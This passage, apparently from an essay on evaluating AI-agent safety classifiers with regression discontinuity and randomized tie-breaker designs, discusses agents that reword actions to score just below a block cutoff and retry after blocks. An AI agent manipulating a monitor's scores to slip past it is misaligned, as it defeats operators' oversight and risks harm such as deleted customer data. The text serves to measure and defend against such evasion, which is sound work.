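where f₊ and f₋ are the densities just above and just below, as in the density test. The trained agent left 880 first attempts above the cutoff and 1,120 below, so q is 21.4%, or 240 actions. These are the 120 actions it moved and another 120 of the same kind that would have scored below 0.80 anyway.

Of the 1,120 actions below the cutoff, 50 caused harm. If none of those 50 were among the 240 manipulated actions, the harm rate of the other 880 is 50/880, or 5.7%. If all 50 were, the rate is zero. This range includes the true rate of 1.1% but is far too wide to guide a decision.

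If a share m of the actions just below the cutoff do harm, and a share q of the actions there have manipulated scores, the rate of harm among the unmanipulated actions is at least (m − q)/(1 − q) (or zero if that is negative) and at most m/(1 − q). The table shows this range when m is 3%.

| Manipulated share of actions just below the cutoff | Lowest possible harm rate of the rest | Highest possible harm rate of the rest |
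|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 0% | 3.2% |

The lower limit falls so far because harm is rare, so a few manipulated actions could account for all of it. With a break-even rate of 2%, blocking at the cutoff is justified only if no more than about 1% of the actions just below it are manipulated. Gerard and colleagues call this maximum share the breakdown point and suggest reporting it in every regression discontinuity study. An operator would struggle to show that the true share is below 1%. With 1,000 actions on each side, the standard error of the density jump was about 10 points, and reducing it to half a point would take 400 times as many actions.

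The bounds are more useful when the outcome is common and no single case can dominate the average. Gerard and colleagues studied unemployment insurance in Brazil, which a laid-off worker could claim only if at least 16 months had passed since the layoff behind their previous claim. The number of layoffs jumped at 16 months, and the size of the jump implied a manipulated share of 6.4%. The estimate that ignores manipulation is that eligibility added 61.9 days without a formal job over two years, while the bounds run from 31.4 to 80.9 days. Over the first six months, the bounds are much tighter, from 26.4 to 38.7 days, because a few very long spells can't move the average as far.

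The bounds fail if manipulation goes both ways, as in the example of hurried and cautious users. The density there was smooth, so q would be zero and the analyst would report a single wrong figure instead of a range. Even when manipulation goes only one way, the bounds don't cover the manipulated actions. A small change in the cutoff wouldn't affect those actions, so they may not matter for setting it, but an operator worried about dangerous agents would most want to know about them.

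Whole-number ratings need a different way of estimating q, because their density has no limit on either side of the cutoff. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) assumes that the distribution of scores would be log-concave without manipulation, which roughly means it would have a single peak. It fits a distribution of that shape to estimate how many cases would have received each score without manipulation. Language models' ratings would often violate this assumption because they cluster on a few numbers.

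### Using noise in the score

Some safeguards give the same action different scores, for example because a language model picks its rating at random from several likely ones. Chance then helps decide which actions the safeguard blocks. The operator can measure this randomness, unlike the randomness in an agent's choice of file names.

*Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that treats the score as an underlying value u, the average over many runs, plus noise. The method assumes that the distribution of the noise is known and that, among actions with the same u, the noise is unrelated to the harm they would do.

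To measure the noise, the operator scores a few hundred logged actions twice more with the same version of the classifier. If the runs are independent, the difference between the two new scores has twice the variance of the noise, so dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2 gives the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose it is 0.05, the noise is normally distributed, and the cutoff is 0.80. An action with an underlying score of 0.75 then has a 16% chance of being blocked, and one at 0.85 has an 84% chance. The log therefore contains both blocked and unblocked actions at each of these underlying scores.

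The log shows the noisy score that decided each action, but not u, so the analyst can't match actions directly. Instead the analyst gives each action a weight that depends on its score, γ₋ for allowed actions and γ₊ for blocked ones, chosen so that for every value of u

∫ γ₋(s) p(s | u) ds over s < c ≈ ∫ γ₊(s) p(s | u) ds over s ≥ c

where p(s | u) is the density of scores for actions with underlying value u. Each kind of action then carries the same expected weight on both sides, so the weighted groups contain the same mix of underlying danger. The difference in their harm is an average effect of blocking over the range of u where both decisions were reasonably likely. With other weights, the analyst can estimate the effect of moving the cutoff or of switching to a less noisy classifier.

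Eckles and colleagues applied this to 11,306 South African patients with HIV, who qualified for immediate treatment if their immune cell count was below 350. They estimated the noise from 553 people whose blood the same laboratory had tested twice. Immediate treatment raised the share of patients still in care a year later by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21. Local linear regression gave 16 points, with an interval from 8 to 25.

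An agent that makes its actions look milder changes u, which the weights balance. It can't foresee the noise on a first attempt. But a retry gets fresh noise, and agents retry only after a block, so the analyst still has to sort by first attempts. The operator should also choose a low estimate of the noise. Eckles and colleagues show that underestimating the noise leaves the method valid but less precise, and they give no such guarantee for overestimating it.

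Low harm rates are a problem for this method too. The possible bias is the largest mismatch between the two sides of the equation, multiplied by how much the harm rate might vary with u. If the analyst assumes only that the rate is between 0 and 1, as Eckles and colleagues did for their patients, a mismatch of 0.01 could shift the estimate by one percentage point, a third of the marginal harm rate in the running example. A tighter limit on the harm rate would reduce the possible bias, but the analyst would have to justify it.

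Designs that rely on noise in the score don't work with a deterministic classifier, because it gives the same action the same score every time, so the chance of a block for a given input is either 0 or 1. Variation in how agents word their commands still supports the continuity assumption, but nobody knows the distribution of that variation, and a command's wording may be related to how dangerous it is.

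A developer could add known noise by asking a model ten independent times whether to block an action, and blocking it if at least eight answers are yes. If the model answers yes 70% of the time, the safeguard blocks the action 38% of the time; at 90%, this rises to 93%. The noise follows the binomial distribution, so the operator doesn't need to score actions repeatedly to estimate it. But the score can take only eleven values, and Eckles and colleagues show that with binomial noise the method generally gives a range for the effect rather than a single estimate, even with unlimited data.

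### Randomizing on purpose

The operator can also randomize some of the treatment assignments after the scores are fixed. In a tie-breaker design, everyone with a high score gets the treatment, nobody with a low score does, and a lottery decides for those in between. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) mentions a Nebraska college aid programme that ranked students and assigned aid this way.

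A safeguard could run every action scoring below 0.78, block every action scoring 0.82 or above, and run or block each action in between with equal probability. Because this random choice doesn't depend on how an action got its score, the actions that run and those that are blocked are alike even if agents manipulated every score in the band. The trained agent's log has a total of 2,000 actions on the two sides of the cutoff, 60 of them harmful. If these are the actions in the band, a random half of them would have a harm rate of about 3.0%, compared with the misleading 4.5% just below a fixed cutoff.

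Alternatively, the operator could draw the cutoff at random between 0.78 and 0.82. An action scoring 0.79 would then have a 25% chance of being blocked, and one scoring 0.81 a 75% chance. The analyst weights each action by one over the probability of the decision it received. These weights become very large near the edges of the band, so the analyst can follow a rule of thumb cited in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (Kluger and Owen, 2021) and leave out actions with a block probability below 10% or above 90%.

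If the operator draws one cutoff for a whole day, actions scoring 0.81 that day are either all blocked or all allowed, and a week of data contains only seven draws. Eckles and colleagues make this criticism of designs that treat a single cutoff as random. If the operator instead draws a new cutoff for every action, a blocked action gets another chance to run each time it is repeated. Drawing the cutoff once per session and logging it with the score avoids both problems, and the same applies to the coin toss.

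Randomizing also saves data. With scores spread evenly and a straight line on each side, Owen and Varian find that the precision relative to a plain regression discontinuity is

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

where Δ is the share of cases in the lottery. The factor is 1.2 if the lottery covers a fifth of the cases, 2.3 if it covers half and 4 if it covers all of them. If the analyst used only the band, estimating a net effect to within one point would take about 1,800 actions that ran and 1,800 that the safeguard blocked, instead of 7,300 on each side of a fixed cutoff. Kluger and Owen get a smaller saving when each design uses its own best bandwidth: the regression discontinuity then needs about 2.8 times as many cases. Their comparison is for a single score, and the lottery also reveals the effect across the rest of the band.

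The results apply only to actions scored within the band, and the band's edges are cutoffs too. If users learn that nothing below 0.78 is ever blocked, some will aim for 0.77, which will change the mix of actions in the band. The comparison within the band will still be fair, but it will apply only to the actions that remain there.

### The harm that randomizing permits

An operator who lets blocked actions run to measure their harm rate knowingly accepts that some will do damage. To measure a harm rate of 3% to within one percentage point, the operator would have to let about 1,100 of them run, and about 33 would do harm. Regression discontinuity needs more data, but it doesn't require the operator to run any action that the safeguard would block.

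A lottery on both sides of the cutoff adds much less harm than one would expect from that figure, because it also blocks actions that would have run. Suppose the band from 0.78 to 0.82 holds 1,000 actions on each side of 0.80, and the harm rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for every 0.01 of score. The lottery runs 500 actions from above the cutoff, which cause 15.5 harms at a rate of 3.1%. It blocks 500 from below the cutoff, which prevents 14.5 harms at a rate of 2.9%. The net effect is one additional direct harm per 2,000 actions. Doubling the width of the band would raise the number of additional harms to four, in line with Owen and Varian's finding that the loss from a lottery grows with the square of its width.

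This reply assumes that the harm rate changes smoothly across the cutoff, which is partly what the operator is trying to check. If the 1,000 actions above the cutoff were production commands that do harm 12% of the time, letting half of them run would cause 60 harms, about 45 more than the lottery prevented. The average also doesn't make up for the loss to a customer whose database the agent deleted because of a coin toss.

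The choice of band matters more than statistical efficiency. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (Li and Owen, 2022) shows for the straight-line model that if the chance of treatment cannot fall as the score rises, an optimal design needs only two probabilities, a lower one below some score and a higher one above it. A safeguard using such a design might block no actions scoring below 0.80 and 98% of those scoring above it. It would let 2% of the most dangerous actions run, which no operator should accept.

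The probability can depend on more than the score, however. Morrison and Owen's *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) includes a version of the problem in which the experimenter uses several characteristics to set a separate probability for each case. An operator could likewise limit the lottery to actions that someone can undo, such as edits under version control or deletions from a test database with a fresh backup. This would exclude leaks, which nobody can undo. The result would then hold only for reversible actions. If production commands cause harm 8% of the time and test commands 2%, a lottery among test commands provides little evidence about whether to block production commands.

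The operator could run every blocked action, whatever its score, in a disposable copy of the system with no network access. This avoids damaging the real system and needs no lottery. But it would not reveal harm the action would have done to other people's systems, or how the session would have continued.

Sending a random share of borderline actions to a human reviewer measures the effect of blocking compared with human review, not with letting the actions run. If the reviewer refuses the dangerous actions, their outcomes are missing again. Human review also gives less protection than it seems to, since Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

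An operator unwilling to run any action that the present rule would block can instead block a random half of the actions scoring between 0.75 and 0.80. This would show how agents respond to a block at those scores, which the operator would not otherwise know when deciding whether to lower the cutoff. The extra blocks would mainly burden users with retries and unfinished tasks, although a badly timed block can itself do harm. Randomizing below the cutoff provides no information about actions scoring above 0.80.
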